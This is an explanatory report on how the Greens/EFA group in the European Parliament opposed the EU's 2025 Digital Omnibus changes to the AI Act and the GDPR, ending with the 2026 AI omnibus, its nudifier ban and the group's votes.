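# The Greens/EFA group and the EU Digital Omnibus: opposition to changes in the AI Act and the GDPR

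## What the Commission proposed in November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of two legislative proposals. In EU usage, an "omnibus" is a single bill that changes several laws. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, the EU law that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. The data omnibus amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, as well as rules on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity reporting. The AI omnibus became law in mid-2026, while the data omnibus was still before the European Parliament in December 2026.

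The Greens/EFA group was one of the package's opponents in Parliament. It combines Green parties with the European Free Alliance, a family of regionalist and minority parties, and includes members from the Pirate movement and the pan-European party Volt. The group held 53 of the 720 seats, about 7%, when the current Parliament first sat in July 2024, so it needs the support of other groups to change or stop a law.

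### How a proposal becomes EU law

Both parts of the package follow the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on one text.

In Parliament, a proposal goes first to one or more specialised committees. A member called the rapporteur drafts the committee's changes, and the other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. After the committee vote, the full assembly (the plenary) can confirm or alter the result, which becomes Parliament's negotiating position. The Council settles its own position, known as a mandate. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. That text becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both approve it.

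The AI omnibus passed through Parliament quickly, in just under seven months. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the committees on the internal market (IMCO) and on civil liberties (LIBE) handled the file. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. For the data omnibus, Parliament made LIBE jointly responsible with the committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE), according to the European Parliament's online summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

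### What the AI Act and the GDPR already required

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. By November 2025, its bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose AI models (large models on which many different products run) already applied, while the duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply.

An AI system can count as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or border control, or if it forms part of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and machinery. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate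 and robust. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements, before the system goes on the market. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, also have duties. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I.

The AI Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards were running late, and the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives this as a main reason for moving the dates, along with the slow designation of national authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

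The GDPR has a different starting point. It applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name is personal data, but so is a customer number or a record of someone's movements if there is a realistic way to trace it back to an individual. Any organisation that decides why and how to use such data (a controller) needs one of six legal bases for doing so. Two of them matter here:

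- Consent means that the person has agreed freely, for a specific purpose and on the basis of clear information. The person can withdraw it at any time.
- Legitimate interest requires no agreement. The controller must pursue a lawful interest, must need the data for it, and must establish that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The person can object.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. It prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

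### The AI omnibus

The central change was a "stop-the-clock" that would postpone duties legislators had already adopted. The Commission proposed a new point in Article 113 that would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of the missing standards.

The Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would begin six months later for the uses in Annex III and twelve months later for the products in Annex I. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late for the waiting period to end by a fixed final date, the duties would begin on that date.

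| Type of high-risk AI system | Original start | Wait after the decision | Latest start | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A decision on 2 February 2027 would have started the duties for a hiring tool on 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, and those for AI in a medical device on 2 February 2028, six months later than planned. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the hiring tool, since the final date would have come first. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), a news article published on launch day, described the change as giving companies "up to 16 months to comply". That figure is the longest possible postponement for Annex III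 uses, for which the wait after a decision would have been six months.

The draft gave the Commission considerable discretion because it set no deadline for the decision and did not define "adequate". According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law), the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. Under that wording, the Commission could arguably have started the transition period before the standards were complete.

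A later start date also gives companies longer to bring high-risk systems to market under an exemption. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Commission stated in a recital that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities would have had to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

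The Commission also proposed to delete a registration duty in the AI Act. A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within an Annex III area, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider has to document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database. The proposal would end the registration but keep the documentation, which national authorities could ask to see. The recitals call registration a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk.

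The other was AI literacy. Article 4 requires all providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The proposal would replace this duty with one on the Commission and the member states, which "shall encourage" companies to take such measures. Training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems would stay.

The rest of the proposal was a mixture of relief for companies and changes in supervision:

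- Providers and deployers of any AI system or model could use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, where necessary and subject to safeguards. The existing permission covers only providers of high-risk systems.
- Lighter documentation rules and lower caps on fines, until then reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), would extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category.
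- Providers of generative AI already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way.
- The AI Office, a department of the Commission, would become the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would need 53 full-time staff.

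### The data omnibus

The second proposal covered many more laws. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) consider the GDPR amendments its most far-reaching part in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study that Parliament's internal market committee requested.

The first of these amendments concerned the definition of personal data, which determines the scope of the whole regulation. According to *EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission proposed keeping the existing definition and adding three sentences to it. Under the first new sentence, information about a person is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because someone else can identify that person. It depends on whether the organisation holding the data has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

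The change matters most for pseudonymised data, which has had direct identifiers removed but can be linked back to a person using further information. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and passes the coded records to a software company. The records remain personal data for the hospital. They would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way of identifying the patients, so the GDPR would in principle not apply to its use of them. This would hold even if the company might later pass the records to someone who could identify the patients, though they would be personal data for that recipient.

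The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the text of the data omnibus, presents this as a clarification that follows the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Latham & Watkins' *Digital Omnibus EU Commission Proposes to Streamline GDPR and EU AI Act* traces the sentence on later recipients to *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The recitals also cite the court's view that identification is not reasonably likely where the law prohibits it, or where it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Commission would adopt a separate legal act setting technical criteria for applying the test.

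A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for training, testing and validating AI systems and models, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The recitals also cover the use of AI, but add the words "where appropriate", and the company would still have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The recitals list several considerations for this, including whether the processing benefits those people and society at large, for example by removing bias, what people can reasonably expect, and whether they have an unconditional right to object. Other considerations are whether the company respects technical signals that tell AI developers not to use a site's data, and whether it prevents the model from reproducing personal data in its output.

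Large training sets also tend to contain special categories of data that developers did not intend to collect, and the Commission proposed a new exception for this data. A developer would have to take steps to avoid collecting it and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, for instance because it required re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the data from influencing or appearing in the output. The exception would not cover developers that need sensitive data for their purpose.

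Cookies and similar tools store information on a person's phone or computer or read it from there. The ePrivacy Directive, last revised in 2009, requires consent for this unless it is technically necessary, while the GDPR governs any later use of personal data. The Commission proposed bringing both steps under the GDPR where an individual's personal data is involved. Access to the device would still generally require consent, except for a closed list of low-risk purposes. A company that had lawfully obtained the data could use it for other purposes on any suitable legal basis, including legitimate interest, though the recitals rule out "continuous monitoring of the data subject's private life".

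Websites would have to respect a refusal for a certain period instead of asking again at each visit. People could also set their choices once, for example in a browser, and websites and apps would have to follow that signal once technical standards were available and a six-month grace period had passed. Media companies would be exempt, because the Commission wanted to protect the advertising revenue that pays for journalism.

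Several smaller GDPR amendments would reduce the duties of controllers. Controllers could refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their right to see their own data by using it for purposes other than data protection. They would have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it was likely to create a high risk for the people affected, and could do so through a single EU portal for cybersecurity incidents. The proposal would also merge three other data laws into the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products and switching between cloud providers. Public authorities could demand data from companies only in public emergencies.

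### The Commission's aim and its figures

The Commission said it wanted to make European companies more competitive by cutting the cost of compliance. It aims to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for SMEs, by the end of 2029. This target covers the Commission's whole simplification programme, of which the digital package was the seventh omnibus, and is not a forecast of the savings from these two proposals.

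The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It expected the data omnibus to save at least €1 billion a year plus €1 billion in one-off costs, for a total of at least €5 billion over three years by 2029. Those components add up to only €4 billion over three years, so the total depends on annual savings above the stated minimum. The news article of the same day described the savings as "up to" €5 billion instead of at least that amount.

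The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for either proposal. It described the amendments as technical and argued that there were no alternative policy options it could meaningfully compare. Instead, a staff working document set out the expected savings and stakeholders' views. In both proposals, the Commission maintained that the changes would preserve the existing level of protection for fundamental rights.

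## The group's objections and its allies in November 2025

The Greens/EFA group objected to the Digital Omnibus before the Commission published it. Drafts of both proposals leaked in early November 2025, and the German news site netzpolitik.org published them, according to datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts*. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, analysed a leaked version on 6 November.

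On 12 November the group wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology policy. In the letter, *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), it asked them to "reverse course" and focus on "actual simplification".

Ten members signed. Terry Reintke and Bas Eickhout are the group's co-presidents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a vice-president, and Alexandra Geese lead its work on digital policy. Anna Cavazzini chaired the internal market committee (IMCO), and Kim van Sparrentak was the group's coordinator there. Tineke Strik and Saskia Bricmont coordinated its work in the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Several signatories knew the laws in question from earlier negotiations. Van Sparrentak had been shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, as had Damian Boeselager on the Data Act and the Data Governance Act, and Markéta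 Gregorová was rapporteur on procedures for enforcing the GDPR.

The group followed the letter with a press release on 18 November, the day before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus. In it, van Sparrentak said it was disappointing to see the Commission "cave under the pressure of the Trump administration and Big Tech lobbies". Gregorová, a Pirate Party member, said she was surprised that the Commission was reopening the GDPR and weakening it "at its core".

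Because the group was responding to a leak, some of its objections no longer matched the text that the Commission published on 19 November:

| The group's objection | Published proposals |
|---|---|
| Delay of the high-risk duties | Included, with fixed final dates |
| End of registration for providers that consider themselves exempt | Included, but they must still document their reasons |
| End of companies' AI literacy duty | Included |
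| Weaker fundamental rights impact assessments | Not included; the Commission plans a template |
| Narrower definition of personal data | Included |
| Tracking cookies without consent | Largely dropped; consent remains the general rule |
| AI training on personal and sensitive data | Included, with conditions |
| Voluntary rules for data intermediaries | Included |
| No impact assessment | Still none |

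### The AI Act: delay and registration

The group argued that a stop-the-clock delay would reward those who had "made an effort to slow" the work on standards and remove any incentive to finish it quickly. The delay was apparently still under discussion then. CMS's *EU's 'Digital Omnibus on AI' points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), a law firm's summary of the leaked draft, lists a one-year grace period for marking AI-generated content but no delay for high-risk systems. The Commission later shortened that grace period to six months and made the high-risk delay the central change.

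The published mechanism gives the incentive argument some support. The start of the high-risk duties would depend on when standards or other support were ready, so a company that wanted more time would gain from slow progress, though only until the final date. The Commission could reduce that gain by relying on its own guidelines instead of waiting for the standards. In its letter, the group named no company and gave no evidence that anyone had deliberately slowed the work.

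The Commission's best reply was that companies could not prepare properly without the standards. A company that worked out its own approach might have to redo it once the standards appeared. The Commission warned that the delays could significantly increase compliance costs for businesses and public authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) made a similar case in February. It also called on legislators to use the extra time to examine whether the Act worked in practice and where it needed improvement.

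Nobody denied that the standards were late, but the parties disagreed about who should bear the consequences. Keeping the original date would put the burden on companies, while postponing it would leave people applying for jobs or loans without the new protections for longer.

On registration, the group accused the Commission of helping providers "that seek to evade the law". William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) compares the old and new wording and shows that providers could already classify their own systems as not high-risk and would still have to document why. The proposal would remove only the requirement to enter these systems in the EU database.

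The Commission replied that registration was disproportionate for such systems. That argument depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, and the register would help outsiders find those that had not. An authority could still demand the documents, but only after learning from a complaint or an inspection that the system existed. Nobody yet knew how often providers would misclassify their systems, because the high-risk rules had not started to apply.

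The group also called the AI literacy rules "much needed". The Commission replied in the recitals that a uniform duty did not suit every type of company and added to the burden on smaller ones. It considered staff training a strategic priority but preferred to promote it through training opportunities, information and the exchange of good practice.

### The GDPR: identifiers, cookies and AI training

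The group predicted that data brokers, which collect and sell information about people, would use the new definition of personal data to escape the GDPR. The brokers would claim they could not identify anyone because they "only" knew a device ID or a cookie number.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Briefing on the leaked EU Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) gives an example of how this could work. A broker collects browsing histories from apps and websites and links them to location data and purchase patterns under the same device ID. If the broker has no realistic means of identifying the people in the dataset, it could sell the data to insurance companies or political campaigns without having to consider whether the buyers could identify them.

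Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, defended the amendments at the launch press conference as targeted and "not a reopening of the GDPR", IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR AI Act* reports. He said they reflected significant judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and opinions of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. In a separate analysis of the definition, the IAPP argues that the Commission tried to capture about a decade of case law, which supervisory authorities and many lower courts had largely ignored. On this view, the change would replace inconsistent practice with a rule that companies could read in the law itself. Euronews (2025) also listed more uniform application of the GDPR across member states as an aim of the package.

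The liberal group Renew Europe thought that the Commission had misconstrued the judgments, and *Commission defends changing scope of personal data in GDPR privacy law* (Moreau, 2025) reported that privacy experts pointed to other interpretations. The Court of Justice would ultimately have to settle the legal question of whether the new wording matches the case law, but whether the law should protect people more strongly than the case law requires is a question of priorities.

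The brokers' argument would not always succeed. The existing definition, which the Commission proposed to keep, lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify a person. A detailed location history often reveals where someone lives. In a joint statement, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, 127 organisations cited an investigation in which commercially traded location data revealed people's home addresses. A broker with such data would struggle to show that it could not identify anyone. The group's prediction is more plausible for sparse data, such as a cookie number linked to a few page visits. A regulator might in such cases have to establish what that particular broker could do with the data before applying the GDPR.

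The objection about cookies concerned a provision that the Commission changed before publishing its proposal. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the leaked draft would apparently have allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data on or from a person's device. The published proposal kept consent as the general rule for access to the device, with a closed list of exceptions. The digital rights network EDRi acknowledged this on launch day in *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025), but considered several of the exceptions too broad.

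Gregorová warned that the changes could open the door to the use of personal and sensitive data in AI training "without sufficient safeguards". McGrath replied that companies could rely on legitimate interest only if they fully complied with the GDPR's existing safeguards. The exception for unintentionally collected sensitive data also had conditions, so the dispute was about whether the safeguards were strong enough.

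The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to letting developers keep such data in a model when removing it took disproportionate effort, because this test starts from the company's effort instead of the individual's rights. It also argued that the rule would give developers less reason to improve "machine unlearning", a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, because authorities would expect them to use it once it became practical.

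In the Commission's favour, a developer that trains a model on a large share of the web cannot check every sentence for remarks about someone's health. Without an exception, one such remark could make it unclear whether the whole training run was legal, even if the developer had tried to filter such remarks out.

### Foreign dependence and the missing impact assessment

The group's broadest argument was that looser rules would deepen Europe's dependence on US and Chinese technology companies. In the letter, it gave the example of the Data Governance Act, which regulates data intermediaries (services that connect organisations holding data with others that want to use it). If these rules became voluntary, the group argued, large cloud providers could bundle such services with their own products and make it harder for customers to leave. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that vague legal tests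 favour companies with large legal teams, which can take more risks than small businesses.

Virkkunen answered that Europe needed to clear away "regulatory clutter" and could not rely on regulation alone. Some of the relief was specifically for smaller companies. In a press release of 19 November, Renew Europe welcomed the merger of the EU's non-personal data laws because it would give young companies a simpler and more predictable framework.

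The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents companies such as Google and Amazon, called the package a welcome step and asked for "bolder action". This is evidence that large US companies expected to benefit, but not that they would gain more than their European competitors. The Commission's savings estimates do not show whether they would, because the largest companies could benefit most even if costs fell for everyone.

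Van Sparrentak's claim about lobbying is hard to test. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. This comparison can show that the Commission and the companies wanted similar things, but not that lobbying changed the Commission's position. Some of the pressure also came from EU governments. France and Germany jointly supported a one-year postponement of certain AI Act duties, and the group's own letter mentioned "some Member States".

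The Digital Omnibus had no impact assessment, which Gregorová said raised serious doubts about whether the Commission could properly consider the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission called the amendments technical and pointed to its consultations. By its count, three public consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence in September and October drew 513, and a separate panel drew 106 from small and medium-sized enterprises.

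Consultations collect participants' views, while an impact assessment is supposed to compare the options and their effects on everyone. The Commission's position therefore depended on its claim that the changes were technical. It could argue that the AI omnibus kept the substantive requirements for high-risk systems and mostly changed when they applied. That defence was weaker for the change to the definition of personal data, which determines whether the GDPR applies.

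### What the group wanted instead

The group accepted that companies had real problems with the EU's digital laws. In the letter, it proposed clear guidelines, better enforcement and "targeted clarifications" where laws imposed duplicate requirements. Van Sparrentak also proposed helpdesks and strategic investment in European technology. She suggested using the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission was still preparing, to align rights and obligations across the EU's digital laws.

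The most ambitious idea was an independent Digital Enforcement Agency. Van Sparrentak said this single authority for the largest companies would replace fragmented supervision with consistent decisions. The group did not set out the agency's powers, staffing or cost in the press release.

Parts of this programme resembled the Commission's own plans. The Commission already ran a service desk for the AI Act and had announced about a dozen sets of guidelines, including some on how the Act fits with other EU laws. It also wanted to centralise more supervision in its AI Office. However, the group wanted a body independent of the Commission, and saw guidance mainly as an alternative to loosening the laws, whereas the Commission planned to do both.

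Guidance would have helped companies with unclear or overlapping duties. With guidance alone, however, companies would still have faced the August 2026 deadline without finished standards. The group proposed finishing the standards sooner, but did not explain in the letter what should happen if they were still missing when the duties began.

### Allies that opposed reopening the laws

The Greens/EFA group's closest ally in Parliament was the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). The S&D letter to Virkkunen, *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), became public on 11 November, a day before the Greens/EFA group sent its own. Its six signatories included Brando Benifei, a rapporteur on the AI Act, and Birgit Sippel, the S&D coordinator in LIBE.

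The S&D "firmly" opposed any delay and wanted the Commission to finish the standards instead of reopening the AI Act. It also called removing Article 27 a red line. That article requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and the published proposal kept this requirement. The S&D went further than the Greens/EFA letter in questioning the wider use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI systems. Like the Greens/EFA group, it was willing to consider changes that removed unnecessary overlap.

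The Left focused on how the package came about. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* that Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the group, planned to send the Commission a written question about the influence of US technology lobbies. About thirty members of The Left, the S&D and the Greens/EFA group were to co-sign it. Co-signing did not commit them to a common position on the legal text.

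Civil society organisations objected most strongly. The 127 signatories of the joint statement, published on 11 November, included EDRi, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb and several trade unions. They urged the Commission to "immediately halt" any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules or the AI Act, and to give companies better guidance instead. BEUC (2025), the European consumer organisation, wrote separately to Virkkunen and McGrath on 12 November, asking them to keep the GDPR's protections and uphold the AI Act.

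EDRi and noyb still opposed the package after it was published. EDRi asked Parliament and the Council to reject the weakening of these laws, although it welcomed the browser signal for refusing tracking as "the one positive element". Max Schrems of noyb called the package "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years" and a gift to large US technology companies.

### Renew's objections to particular changes

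Renew Europe supported the Commission's simplification programme and objected only to parts of it. Its president, Valérie Hayer, and four other members signed Renew Europe's *Digital Package* (2025), a letter to von der Leyen dated 12 November. They asked the Commission to withdraw changes to the rules on sensitive data and cookies, the definition of personal data, and the registration duty. They agreed closely with the Greens/EFA group on registration, warning that providers could exempt their systems "without any public trace or scrutiny". They did not oppose a delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems.

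Renew was mainly concerned that the leaked draft would limit the GDPR's special protection to data that "directly" revealed a characteristic such as a person's health or political opinions. The Greens/EFA group had not mentioned this provision in its letter. Data from which such a characteristic could only be inferred would have lost the protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of location data from an employee's work phone, which a courier company tracks and uses to infer an illness from regular visits to a clinic.

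The Commission dropped this change before publication (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Renew credited its own letter, but the S&D had raised the same objection a day earlier and the Commission faced criticism from many sides, so it is difficult to credit any one group.

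Renew's members still differed in emphasis after publication. Svenja Hahn, its coordinator in IMCO, praised the "much needed simplification", while Fabienne Keller, its coordinator in LIBE, warned that some provisions would erode key principles of the GDPR. Renew also supported merging data laws under the Data Act, which the S&D had warned could make the rules more complicated.

These differences mattered because the opponents lacked a majority. According to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*, the S&D, the Greens/EFA group and The Left planned to reject the proposals, while the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) welcomed them. At the start of the parliamentary term, the three opponents held 235 seats. Adding all 77 Renew members would have brought them to 312, short of the 361 needed for a majority of the full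 house. Agence Europe noted that the EPP could also pass the package with groups further to the right, as it had recently done with changes to the EU's rules on corporate due diligence.

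## How the AI Act changes became law with most of the group's votes

Opponents of the Digital Omnibus could not stop the AI omnibus, and most Greens/EFA members eventually voted for it. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring would have begun.

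That date put pressure on everyone in the negotiations. Without a new law by 2 August, companies would have faced the duties before the standards were ready. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) describes meeting the deadline as a priority for both Parliament and the Council. Parliament held four main votes, two on its negotiating position and two on the deal with the Council:

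| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Committees (IMCO and LIBE), negotiating position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Plenary, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | Committees, final deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Plenary, final deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |

### The Grok scandal and the nudifier ban

The Commission had not proposed a ban on nudifiers, AI tools that make sexualised or nude images of real people without their consent. Demand for a ban grew after Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature in late December 2025 to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls.

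AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). xAI restricted the feature to paying subscribers and later blocked it wherever such images are illegal, but AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions.

The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In March it confirmed that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban AI systems that could make such images. The AI omnibus was already before Parliament and the Council, so it offered a quick way to close the gap.

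The Greens/EFA group claimed credit for the ban on AI "nudifiers". On 18 March, Greens/EFA (2026) said that Parliament's text included the ban "thanks to a Greens/EFA initiative". Eight days later, the group traced the ban to one of its own amendments in *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (2026). Van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the group in IMCO, said the group had to "push hard against Conservatives".

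The claim is plausible for Parliament's text, but others also wanted the ban. The Next Web credits a coalition of 57 members of Parliament, which must have included some from other groups because the Greens/EFA group had only 53. The article mentions the Greens only as critics of the relief for industrial AI.

National governments had more power over the outcome. France and Spain pushed for the ban in the Council, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole law unless it included the ban. Under the Council's voting rules, four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law, and these four have about 46%. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March, a day before the centre-right and centre-left in Parliament agreed on theirs. The group may well have brought the ban into Parliament's text, but by then the ban had strong support in the Council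 too.

### What the ban covers

The regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, both applying from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. *Plenary round-up*, a summary from Parliament's research service, says the agreed text upholds Parliament's position on non-consensual sexual content (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026).

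A provider breaks the ban by selling or launching a system whose purpose is to make such material. The ban can also apply to a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Examples in the recitals include filters, training the model to refuse certain requests, and systems for detecting abuse.

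Gregorová, the group's negotiator in LIBE, said in March that providers would have to take "all necessary measures" against misuse, but the legal test is less demanding. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider could therefore comply even if a few users still found a way around its safeguards.

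Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the AI Act. A pupil who makes a nude image of a classmate could therefore face criminal prosecution but would not fall under this ban. The ban mainly makes such tools harder to obtain.

There are several limits:

- The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or partly nude images in which no intimate parts are visible.
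- Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image does not count as manipulation.
- Medical uses and virtual try-on apps remain legal if they show no intimate parts or the person has consented, and doctors can treat people who are unable to consent.
- Police and people testing a system's safeguards can generate child sexual abuse material where national law gives them the right to do so.

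### The dispute over regulated products

Parliament's other main dispute was about AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In early March, negotiations were also stuck on the powers of the Commission's AI Office. On 5 March, Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Act Omnibus* that political groups were considering splitting the vote to get around the impasse. The 11 March agreement combined the nudifier ban with lighter rules for AI in products such as medical devices and industrial machinery.

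Arba Kokalari, the EPP member who led the file in IMCO, argued that the law should remove overlaps with product legislation. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have to show that the same product meets two sets of requirements. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said legislators should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

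Van Sparrentak said the plan would complicate the rules by replacing one standard for high-risk AI with twelve. The number apparently comes from the twelve product laws listed in the AI Act, whose requirements apply alongside its own. Companies that make several kinds of products could then face different AI rules for each. Despite this, she and most of her group voted for Parliament's position on 26 March.

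The dispute continued in the trilogue, where a twelve-hour negotiating round ended without a deal in late April. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA blamed the EPP and Commission Vice-President Virkkunen, accusing them of acting on orders from von der Leyen and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and using a far-right majority in Parliament to stall the talks. This is one participant's account of a closed meeting.

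The statement also shows that the group had changed its position on the delay. In November it had opposed postponing the high-risk duties. By the end of April, it was warning that the EPP might miss the deadline for postponing them, and van Sparrentak predicted a "total legal vacuum of chaos" for European industry. The standards were still unfinished, and the group now considered it dangerous for the duties to take effect in August without a new law.

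Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists the deal's main points as new deadlines, the nudifier ban and an end to overlapping rules for machinery. Of the twelve product laws in the main regime, only the machinery law was moved out.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For AI covered by the other eleven laws, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements. It can limit them only where the product law offers at least equivalent protection, and it cannot reduce overall protection.

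The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. An AI feature used only for convenience or to improve performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June, after Parliament's votes that month (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

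### How the group voted

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) show that 38 Greens/EFA members voted for Parliament's negotiating position on 26 March, 7 voted against it and 3 abstained. Nine of the ten members who had signed the group's November letter voted in favour. The tenth, Saskia Bricmont, voted against, along with Mélissa Camara, David Cormand, Vicent Marzà Ibáñez, Tilly Metz, Mounir Satouri and Marie Toussaint. Cristina Guarda, Leoluca Orlando and Benedetta Scuderi abstained.

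On 16 June, 35 members of the group voted for the final deal, 2 voted against and 9 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Support was about 76% of the group's voting members, slightly down from about 79% in March, but more of the others abstained instead of voting against.

The group's allies from November split over the deal. The S&D backed it by 114 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, while The Left opposed it by 31 to 8, with 2 abstentions.

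Roll calls do not record members' reasons, but the debate on 15 June suggests why the group was divided. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that both the Greens/EFA group and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act. Both also welcomed the nudifier ban. Members had to accept or reject the deal as a whole, so those who agreed on both points could still vote differently.

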